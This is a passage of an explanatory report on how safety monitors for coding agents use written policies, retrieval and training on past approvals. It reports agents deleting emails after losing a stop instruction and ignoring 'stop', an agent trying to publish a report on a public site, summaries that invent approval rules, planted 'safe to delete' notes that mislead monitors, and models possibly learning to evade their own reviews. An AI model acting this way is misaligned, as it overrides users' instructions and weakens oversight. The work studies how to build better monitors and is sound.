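Whoever writes a policy therefore also has to settle who decides the cases it doesn't cover. Auto mode treats an unlisted outside address as a risk and blocks data going there, but it generally allows an action that matches no block rule. The engineer writes a soft deny for every directory on the disk, so she still decides on any deletion the policy doesn't otherwise cover.

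Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They argued that contracts between people can leave a lot out because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that his contract never mentions, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. A modern language model would probably avoid the vase too, but general custom can't fill the gaps in a policy about this team's disk.

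The other cause of gaps is that authors leave out what seems obvious to them, as the interns did when they handed over their patients. A form can help, as it does in hospitals. Anthropic's guide suggests headings such as trusted domains, sensitive data and production systems, but none specifically for files that have no backup.

Claude Code can also draft entries by scanning the project's files and the commands its agent ran recently. The scan will pick up servers that people use, but it can miss the unlabeled server that everybody leaves alone, because that server won't be in anyone's commands.

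Anthropic suggests starting with a few entries and adding the rest as blocks come up. This works well for missing permissions, because the user notices when the monitor blocks something harmless and adds a line. But a missing prohibition produces no block, so the user may find out only after some harm, such as a directory disappearing, or not at all. A policy that grows only in response to blocks will therefore tend to become more permissive over time.

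### Rules and the reasons behind them

A stated reason can help with cases the author didn't foresee. Suppose the engineer adds to her soft deny: "Results on this disk may exist nowhere else, and some took months to produce." The monitor can now infer that compressing `runs_2023` is acceptable if the agent checks the archive before removing the originals, and that emptying a results file is as bad as deleting it.

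A reason can also show where a rule goes too far. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked in 1958 whether a ban on vehicles in a park should stop people from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the likely reasons for the ban, such as noise and danger, don't apply to it. Similarly, on the shared disk, the soft deny covers an empty directory that the agent created by mistake a minute ago, even though the reason for the soft deny doesn't apply to that directory.

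A monitor that can set a rule aside when the reason for it seems not to apply will sometimes misjudge whether it applies. If the script that produced the old results is still in the repository, the monitor may conclude that anyone could reproduce them, unaware that the input data are gone. Purposes are even easier to interpret too broadly. A monitor could easily mistake a sentence explaining that the disk needs 200 gigabytes free by tonight for permission to delete things, and auto mode's monitor already tends to find permission where the user gave none.

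One compromise is to let the monitor use the reason for a rule to block an action that no rule mentions, but not to lift the rule when the reason seems not to apply. The engineer would then have to approve the removal of the agent's stray directory, which is a minor inconvenience.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of command rules that each include a written justification, such as that the command only inspects pull requests. The software matches these rules against the opening words of a command, so the justifications are presumably meant for people. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same monitor with and without reasons in its policy. The engineer could run a small test by giving her monitor the same transcripts under both versions of the policy and comparing its decisions.

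### How well models follow what is written

The best evidence on written context comes from coding agents. Many of them read a file called AGENTS.md, the equivalent of CLAUDE.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 real programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The agents' success rate was 2.4% higher on average with the files than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 2%, which could also be due to chance, and raised the cost of each task by 23%.

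The agents did act on the files. They used a particular package tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Most files also contain a general overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach the relevant code as agents without one.

A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), points the same way. It tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories, with and without a context file. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts without the file and 56% with it, while Codex succeeded in 59% without it and 57% with it. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. Khatri also examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked programming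 skill, which no file could supply. When the file mentioned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. The warning may have caused this drop, but with so few tasks it could also be chance.

This evidence is only indirect for monitors, which don't have to write working code. Written context may well help monitors more than it helps agents, because a monitor often lacks a single fact, such as who owns a directory, that one line can supply. The finding most likely to carry over is that models act on specific instructions and get little from general description. If it does, a written ban on touching `/shared/visitors` will help a monitor more than a paragraph about how the team organises its disk.

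Long lists of instructions are harder to follow than short ones. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, avoided forbidden words 95% of the time when that was its only instruction, and wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time. If a model follows each of ten independent rules 95% of the time, it follows all ten about 60% of the time. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked models to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them.

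Newer models probably do better, and the monitor's task is easier in one respect. A report writer has to satisfy every instruction at once, but a given deletion usually falls under one or two rules, and the monitor mainly has to notice which ones. Having to find those rules is still an argument against a policy of several hundred lines, because each line the engineer adds for a rare case is more text the monitor has to search to find the rules for common cases.

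### What a summary leaves out

People also give instructions in conversation and never put them in a file. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her post, which Willison reproduces, her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the session, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to terminate it on the computer it was running on.

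This is her own account, and she wasn't sure it was complete. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her accepting that she might have missed something.

This kind of summarising is called *compaction*. The summary has to keep the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, or the work would stall. But it may omit an instruction not to act yet, because the agent can carry on without it. A monitor that reads the same shortened session then won't have the instruction either.

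In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox case 100 times with an open-weight model. The agent never deleted an email before the summary, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 sessions.

| After the summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction survived | 25 | 2 |
| The instruction was missing | 75 | 28 |

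When the researchers repeated the instruction in the next message, deletions fell to 13 sessions in 100. So losing the instruction caused many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it was in the message.

Across a broader set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Most tests placed the constraint at the start of a session of about 100,000 tokens, and some sessions were unrelated conversations joined together, which probably made the constraint easier to lose. In one setting with sessions of 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived. But when Wang and colleagues used real coding sessions with constraints that developers had written, no method kept more than 29%.

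Summarizing an agent's session weakens local rules most. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents from seven model families a rule and later asked them to break it. They never broke it with the full session available, but did so 30% of the time after a summary, ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for general safety norms such as not destroying a production database. Models learn those general norms in training, whereas the ban on touching `/shared/visitors` exists only in the text. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones preserve more rules. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% with a 300-word limit to 23% with a 15-word limit.

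Repeated summaries make the problem worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) condensed the instructions of 20 real agents with Claude Code's summarization prompt. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did.

Plain facts disappear too. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about them. For the other 12, it reported that it no longer had the information rather than making up an answer. A monitor that detected such a gap could at least ask the engineer.

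The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the part of the session that the software condenses. In Chen's tests, the violation rate did not rise when the rules were in the system prompt, which the software leaves intact, but it rose 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message. In auto mode, the engineer's written policy is protected in the same way, because the software supplies it separately from the conversation. Wang and colleagues used a model to extract instructions given in conversation and attached the list to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

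When the user changes her mind, somebody also has to remove the old entry from the stored list. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes a colleague who approved a change and then withdrew his approval. The summary recorded a conditional approval, and the agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent didn't make the change in any of the four.

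Summaries can also contain made-up restrictions. Chu found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries from two small models on new tasks. In an earlier set of tasks, most unsupported restrictions came from the agent's reasoning that some ordinary action needed approval. Its standing instructions had included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, unsupported restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The engineer would therefore do better to name the directories that need her approval than to write "be careful with deletions".

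## Letting the monitor look things up

The engineer's policy makes the monitor block deletions on the shared disk until she names the directory. The policy doesn't record who owns each directory, and she could never keep such a list complete. But the file system already stores an owner for every directory, and the backup software logs what it has copied. *Retrieval* means fetching documents or current facts like these when the monitor makes a decision, so that nobody has to put them in the policy beforehand.

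### From a command to a question

If the agent proposes to delete `/shared/runs_2023`, retrieval could work like this.

1. The monitor, or the software that runs it, turns the command into questions. Who owns the directory? When did anyone last open a file in it? Does a backup exist?
2. The software sends each question to a system that can answer it, using read-only queries so that the lookup changes nothing.
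3. It adds the answers to the monitor's input, next to the transcript and the policy. Here, the owner is another user, someone opened a file nine days ago, and there is no backup.
4. The monitor decides, and with those answers it would very likely block the deletion.

Documents need a search instead of a direct query. The software usually cuts them into passages and ranks the passages against the question. It can count the words each passage shares with the question or compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then adds the top few passages to the monitor's input.

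| What the monitor consults | On the shared disk | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents | A wiki page on how the team uses the disk | The author may have left two years ago |
| Past cases | The engineer's refusal last month to let an agent delete `/shared/runs_2022` | The new case may differ in the one respect that mattered |
| Current state | The directory's owner, last use and backups as of now | It covers only what some system records |

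Past cases can show the monitor what the engineer can't put into words, such as how she weighs a needless interruption against the loss of someone's results. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests a similar idea by giving a language model a scored example before it scores answers, to anchor its scale.

Retrieval helps most when the judge couldn't have known the answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), small language models judged whether answers to factual questions were right, either from memory or with three retrieved passages. Retrieval raised accuracy in every combination the researchers tried, by between 3 and 44 percentage points. The largest gain was on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure subjects, where one judge's accuracy rose from 44% to 88%. A monitor can't have learned in training who owns a directory on a private disk, so it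 should also gain a lot from retrieval, provided the answer is recorded somewhere.

### A reviewer with the whole repository

OpenAI has compared judges with and without this kind of access in code review. Most earlier automated reviewers received only the *diff* (the lines that a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. A diff can look correct and still break a function in another file that relied on the old behaviour.

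In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 either the diff alone or the whole repository and the ability to run code. Human reviewers judged the comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. With the diff alone, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and code execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. (Dedicated training for code review improved the results further.)

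Missed bugs and false alarms both fell. OpenAI can also tell a reviewer to report everything it suspects or only what it is sure of, but, like retuning a monitor, that reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Information from outside the diff can reduce both.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a trained reviewer that uses this access to compare the stated purpose of a change with what the diff does, follow dependencies through the codebase, and run the code and its tests. The study gave GPT-5 the repository and the ability to run code together, so it doesn't separate the value of reading more from the value of running the change. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a short report of what a command had done prevented nearly all the harm, which suggests that running the change may account for much of the benefit.

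The human judgments are also less certain than they seem. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) says that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct. She had dismissed some comments on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. The engineers who graded the comments were missing much of the same context as the diff-only reviewer. If they wrongly rejected comments that depended on distant parts of the code, the study would understate the benefit of repository access.

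In daily use at OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure depends on people who know the code, but it doesn't distinguish ignored comments that were wrong from those that were right but not worth the trouble.

### When added context doesn't help

Independent tests of code review are less encouraging. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, collected 200 proposed changes from 50 repositories, with 1,505 problems that experienced engineers had confirmed. They tested each of five models with no extra code, with three passages found by one of two search methods, and as an agent that searched the repository itself using Claude Code. The averages over the five models are as follows.

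| What the reviewer received | Comments that matched a confirmed problem | Confirmed problems found |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its description | 8.4% | 36.3% |
| Also three passages with similar words | 8.5% | 35.8% |
| Also three passages with similar meaning | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Whatever the agent chose to look up | 17.5% | 5.4% |

The retrieved passages made almost no difference, partly because 754 of the 1,505 problems were visible in the change alone, and partly because code that resembles the change isn't necessarily code the change affects. On the shared disk, a search for text similar to "delete runs_2023" might return notes on how to delete things, when the monitor needs a note about whose results those are.

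The agents were right more often when they commented, but they commented far less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's share of correct comments rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while the share of problems it found fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. GPT-5.2's share of problems found fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. The paper's text says that GPT-5.2's precision also fell, but the table shows a small rise, from 7.0% to 9.9%. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better than others. A reviewer can sensibly say little to avoid annoying people, but a monitor used as a gate lets the action run whenever it says nothing.

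*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that all eight models tested reviewed code better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details of tests and program behaviour. Kumar attributes this to the models spreading their attention too thinly over long inputs. But 500 tokens is little extra text for a modern model, so the content or layout of the additions may have mattered more than their length.

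The benefit of extra context also depends on what the model is asked to report. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports that the best selection of extra code improved results by 3.76 points when the model listed every issue it found, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main one. A monitor might make better use of what it looks up if it first lists everything that could be wrong with a deletion, though nobody seems to have tried this with a gate.

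### The facts Anthropic added to auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic had given auto mode's monitor a few facts that the software checks for itself.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the repository is public or private | Public code is no secret, while private code may be |
| The current *git status*, before a command that could discard work | `git reset --hard` erases changes that nobody has saved in a commit, and the status shows whether there are any |
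| Whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted | The same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where it lands |

A monitor may need to look up facts that the transcript leaves out. Two `git reset --hard` commands look the same in a transcript even if one would erase a day's work and the other would erase nothing. Where the agent sends data also matters. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

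Anthropic made these additions during a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety problems. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some that the monitor missed. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more facts about its environment. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

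That figure covers both the attacks Anthropic had received and a second set it never had access to. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000 attacks. The new version would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses, or 7.8%. So the improvement seems to hold for unfamiliar attacks, though perhaps slightly less well than for familiar ones.

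It is harder to tell how much of the fall in misses came from the lookups, because Anthropic added new rules on handling confidential data at the same time and didn't publish results for the facts without the rules. It also doesn't report how many acceptable actions the new version blocks, and a monitor that had only become stricter could show the same fall. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

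None of the new facts would protect the colleague's results, because the shared disk isn't a git repository and the monitor still wouldn't know who owns the directory.

### Why one checked line can beat a long transcript

Anthropic had earlier found that its monitor did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Adding facts about the environment need not reverse the decision to leave those out, because the facts come from a different source. If the agent writes that `runs_2023` is abandoned, the monitor receives the conclusion it is supposed to check, whereas if the software checks the file system, the result doesn't depend on how careful or honest the agent is.

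The answer is also short, which helps because long inputs can themselves cause errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact and the input was well within their claimed limits. The fall persisted when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they blocked the models from attending to it, so distraction wasn't the whole cause.

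*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of between 2 and 64 turns. When a single transcript contained nothing that distinguished acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, as with the two disks, the monitors scored at chance (49.6% to 50.3%) at every length. When the researchers gave the monitors a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, scores varied mostly by model. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores didn't predict the drop. Anyone choosing a monitor for an agent that works all day should therefore test it on sessions of that length.

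Having the model recite the relevant evidence before it tackles the problem partly helps, because it turns a long task into a short one. The engineer's monitor could write out the command, the owner, the backup status and the rule that applies, then decide from those. It would still have to pick the right evidence from the transcript. If it left out her message about the visiting group, it would be deciding from an incomplete summary, as an agent does after compaction.

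### What a search can't find

A monitor can look up only what a person or system has recorded. Trębacz says that even a reviewer with the whole repository usually lacks the developer's intentions and often the full environment, so it still has to guess. Retrieval can still help identify what it has to guess. In a July 2026 audit of coding tasks, OpenAI left the final judgment to people but gave investigating agents access to each task's repository and tests, partly so they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code resolves from instructions that were incomplete.

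An empty search result is easy to mistake for proof that a deletion is safe. Suppose, as before, that 10% of directories like this one hold an only copy, and that colleagues have left a "do not delete" note for 60% of those. If the monitor searches and finds no note, the chance that the directory holds an only copy falls from 10% to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. With the values used earlier for this disk, blocking the deletion is still better whenever that chance is above about 2%. Colleagues would have to leave notes for more than 82% of the only copies before a missing note justified a deletion.

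The monitor also has to use its lookups, and use them to find the right information. Auto-review rarely uses its read-only lookups, perhaps because most requests don't need them, or because the model doesn't detect when it lacks information. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that most judges with tools get them only after training, so they never learn to combine tool use with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their code-reviewing agents have a related problem, a kind of tunnel vision caused by searching too narrowly.

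Anthropic's approach to git status always supplies a particular fact with a particular kind of command, so the monitor doesn't have to decide to look it up. The engineer's company could do the same for deletions on shared disks by always supplying the owner and the backup status. But somebody has to foresee which facts each kind of command will need. No one has set up a lookup for the unlabeled server that everybody leaves alone, and nothing would prompt the monitor to check why they do.

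### Wrong answers and planted ones

An accurate record can still mislead a monitor. On Unix systems, a copied directory normally belongs to whoever copied it. So if the engineer once copied her colleague's results to the shared disk, the file system may list her as their owner, and the monitor may conclude that she is free to delete them. An agent can cause the same confusion without meaning to, by copying files or changing their ownership to get past an error. A monitor that later checks who owns the directory would be relying on a record that the agent had altered.

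Free text can also mislead the monitor. A file in `runs_2023` might contain the note "old test output, safe to delete", which could be out of date or planted by an attacker for the monitor to find. A monitor that searches documents is again exposed to the planted instructions that Anthropic kept out by removing tool results. In an example of agents that scan code for security flaws, OpenAI tells them to treat repository text "as evidence, never as instructions". That is sound advice, but it relies on the model to follow it, and people have misled monitors before. By contrast, ordinary software enforces the approvals in that example.

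The facts Anthropic added are safer because stating whether a destination is public, private or trusted leaves little room for persuasion. Where possible, the engineer should prefer lookups that return a name, a date or a yes or no, from a system that the agent can't write to. Her wiki page about the disk would still be useful, but she could let the monitor use it only as a reason to block.

### What a lookup costs

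Reviewing the diff alone is the fastest way to review code, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. Delay matters more for a gate, because the agent waits for each verdict, and OpenAI tracks the time that Auto-review adds. Extra computation isn't always worth the wait. In OpenAI's tests on bugs that people had already confirmed, the code reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with little computation, and adding more mostly reduced false alarms. With little computation, its performance dropped faster on code written by a model, which is the case that matters for monitoring agents.

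The value of a lookup depends on how likely it is to change the decision. On the disk where 10% of directories hold an only copy, a perfect lookup would recover the 0.9 per request lost to missing context. If one directory in a thousand held an only copy, the same lookup would gain 0.05 per request. A monitor could therefore check the owner before it allows the deletion of a large, old directory and skip the check for files in `/shared/tmp`.

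The monitor could also look things up only when a quick first check has flagged a command. In Anthropic's March test, the first stage flagged about one acceptable action in twelve, so most actions would run without delay. But a command like `make clean && make` looks routine, and if the first check passes it, the monitor would never look up what the command deletes.

Sometimes the backup system won't answer in time. When a review by Auto-review times out, OpenAI's Codex reports the timeout to the agent separately from a refusal and notes that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The action could still be unsafe, so on the shared disk the monitor should hold the deletion and retry the query.

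## Training the monitor on past decisions

A lookup can supply a directory's owner and the date of its last backup, but not the engineer's sense of how much those facts should matter. Her past approvals and refusals reflect some of that judgment, and a developer can fine-tune a monitor on them or on a document she has written. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its answers) instead of its input.

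### Imitation and context distillation

To train a model to imitate the human reviewer's decisions, the developer collects transcripts that end in a proposed action and pairs each with her verdict. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make her verdict more probable. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists two other methods that developers use to train judges. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for verdicts that software can confirm are correct.

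*Context distillation* starts from a document, such as her policy for the shared disk. The model answers a set of cases with the document in its input, and the developer trains a copy to give the same answers without the document. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) explains that the teacher (the original) and the student (the copy) start out as the same model and differ only in their input. Other kinds of distillation usually pass knowledge from a large model to a small one.

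*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In slightly different symbols, it is

loss = E over *x* of [ KL( *T*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ *S*(*y* | *x*) ) ]

- *x* is a case, here a transcript that ends in a proposed action.
- *c* is the document.
- *y* is a possible answer, here "allow" or "block".
- *T*(*y* | *c*, *x*) is the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* after reading both the document and the case.
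- *S*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives the same answer after reading only the case. Training changes *S* and leaves *T* alone.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of *T* × log(*T* / *S*). It is zero when teacher and student agree, and large when the student thinks an answer unlikely that the teacher favours.
- E over *x* is the average over the training cases.

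Suppose the agent proposes to delete `/shared/visitors/logs`. The teacher, which is given the policy, blocks the deletion with probability 0.95, but the student blocks it with probability only 0.40 without the policy. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.60), or about 0.70. If training raises the student's probability to 0.90, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

Fine-tuning the monitor on the text of the engineer's policy, though seemingly simpler, might just make it better at writing disk policies. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out that fine-tuning a model on a text makes it expect more text of that kind, whereas putting the text in a prompt makes the model respond in light of it.

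Distillation frees the space the document would take up in the input. A rule in the weights also can't be lost when software summarises a long session. But the student learns only how the teacher applied the document to the training cases. If no case involves the visiting group's folders, the student may never learn to protect them. If the teacher mistakes "clean up" for permission to force-push, the student will learn the same mistake. Distillation also doesn't add anything the engineer left out of the policy.

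Early work mostly distilled one fixed text, such as a set of principles. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses the method to add new knowledge, and *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains a separate module of weights for a document. If the document changes, that module should be easier to replace than knowledge spread through the whole model.

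### What a verdict leaves out

A model can learn things from past decisions that the engineer couldn't write down. If she lets the agent delete old logs but not old results, and is a little more lenient when the disk is nearly full, the model can pick up both habits without anyone stating a rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares written policies to civil law, which relies on legal codes, and past decisions to common law, which relies on earlier rulings.

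Unlike a common-law judge's ruling, an approve-or-deny label comes without reasons. Suppose the engineer refused to let an agent delete `/shared/runs_2022` last month. She may have refused because of the directory's owner, its size, the missing backup or because she was about to go home. Training favours whatever best separates her refusals from her approvals, which could be the word "runs" in the path. An approval is even harder to interpret, since she might have checked the directory, trusted the agent or not read the request. The labels also give a refusal that saved months of work the same weight as one that saved an afternoon.

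Some of a reviewer's reasons for past decisions won't be in the transcript. If she decided differently on two identical transcripts because of a fact that appears in neither, training can't teach the monitor to tell them apart. The developer would have to add that fact to the training input and supply the same kind of fact whenever the monitor makes a decision.

### Learning the reflex

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. On the disk where 10% of directories hold the only copy of their data, an engineer would match that rate if she read 30% of requests and approved the rest unread. Her record over 10,000 requests would be as follows:

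| | She approved | She refused |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 scratch directories | 9,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 only copies | 700 | 300 |

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on this record and even tells it exactly which directories hold an only copy. The monitor will learn that she approves deleting an only copy 70% of the time. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it will approve all 1,000 deletions, including the 300 she caught.

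Comparing the monitor with her record wouldn't reveal the problem. The last column uses the same values as before (+1 for deleting scratch, −50 for deleting an only copy).

| | Agreement with her record | Only copies deleted | Average value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 100% | 700 | −2.6 |
| Monitor that approves everything | 97% | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Monitor that blocks only copies and nothing else | 93% | 0 | 0.9 |

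The perfect monitor looks worse than the one that approves everything, because it is marked wrong for blocking 700 deletions that she waved through. Real tests can have the same bias, including Trębacz and colleagues' comparison of Auto-review with users' approvals.

In this example, the model estimates the chance of refusal at 30% for an only copy and zero for scratch, so a developer can get every case right by blocking anything above 10%. This works because the engineer's attention was random, which real attention probably isn't. If she stops to check commands that look alarming but never the deletion of an old directory that looks unimportant, the model will estimate zero for those deletions too, and no threshold will separate them from scratch.

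At least one system already learns from approvals as they come in. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent with a small statistical classifier that decides when to check in with the developer. The classifier uses 13 features of each proposed action, such as the size of the change and the number of earlier approvals and denials, and updates after every decision. Five approvals on a utility file make it less likely to ask about that file again. In the paper's test, an approval rate of 90% or more also set a general preference for fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user approves actions at least that often.

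Hedwig has some protection against this. Fixed limits apply before the classifier, the agent still checks in when it reads a file for the first time, and developers can withdraw a permission it has inferred. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help to separate judgment from habit. OpenAI recommends widening the Codex sandbox when too many harmless requests reach the monitor, instead of "teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever".

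### Better labels

A developer can start by finding out which approvals reviewers thought about. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. The developer could then train the monitor only on decisions by reviewers who catch the planted errors. Dropping decisions made late in a session may also help, since Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on. But even a reviewer who reads every request carefully may not know who owns the directory involved.

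Labels made after the outcome is known can correct that. If the colleague comes back and asks where her results went, the approval becomes an example of a mistake. *CODA* (2025) used a similar filter to train a judge of computer-using agents. Two large models supplied the judgments, and the researchers kept only the 4,700 that matched verified results. The trained judge was more precise on two sets of tasks outside its training data.

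Outcomes are also an incomplete check on past decisions. When the engineer refuses a deletion, the directory stays, and she may never learn whether anyone needed it. Outcomes therefore reveal bad approvals much more often than needless refusals, and a monitor trained on a record corrected using outcomes could become too strict. Labels based on outcomes also depend on luck. If an agent deletes a colleague's directory without permission and a backup happens to exist, the files can be restored, but the engineer would still want the next such deletion blocked.

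Recording the reasons for decisions addresses a different weakness, which is that the model can learn to rely on the wrong feature. In *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, each case in the judge's memory includes a human-approved label, the rationale, the agent's actions and the supporting evidence. The judge retrieves the three closest cases and must cite evidence for its own verdict. A developer could also train a monitor on records like these. The engineer would only need to write a line for each refusal and for a random sample of approvals, and having to explain an approval might make her read the request.

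Careful people also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had three simulated reviewers, each a language model with a different attitude to risk, label the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real people might agree more or less than these personas. To account for disagreement, Turan treats a label as a spread of opinions. If two of three reviewers would block an action, the training target is two thirds rather than "block".

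High average agreement can hide disputed cases. Two members of Majumdar's team agreed well when they labelled social media posts for harm (0.81 on a similar scale). But when the annotators had to pick the better of two conflicting labels that models had given a post, their agreement fell to 0.27. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) flagged borderline agent sessions in *AgentAuditor* and published strict and lenient versions of their labels. The engineer's team could use such cases to find where the policy needs another line, or which requests should still go to a person.

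### OpenAI's trained code reviewer

OpenAI trained its code reviewer specifically for review and gave it access to the repository and the ability to run code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the trained GPT-5-Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5. Its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex, found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 with repository access. The paper shows these gains in charts but doesn't state their size.

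The training reflected a choice about errors. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for comments that people would trust, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. It values a comment at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

To use invented figures, if a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five, then a comment is worth making once it has about a 23% chance of being correct. For the shared disk, if a comment could save 1,000 hours of lost work, the same formula lowers the threshold to about 0.025%. A monitor that guards against irreversible deletions should therefore be far more willing to raise false alarms than OpenAI's reviewer is.

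OpenAI also uses automated graders to check code while it trains the models that write it, and it keeps these graders separate from the reviewer. A grader can be oversensitive, because false alarms in training don't bother anyone. It can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer gets ambiguous code with incomplete specifications, and each false alarm reduces trust in it. OpenAI warns that a single system for both jobs could fail at both. A model that learns to score well with the grader may start to write overcautious or stylised code, which is harder to review well.

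The code's writer and reviewer aren't fully separate, since the same underlying model does both jobs. To check whether the model has learned to evade its own reviews, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer's comments lead to code changes. This happens for 46% of comments on code written by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. OpenAI considers these rates similar and takes them as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened. But the comparison covers only problems the reviewer raised, so it would miss any that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing.

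### Reading a policy or learning from labels

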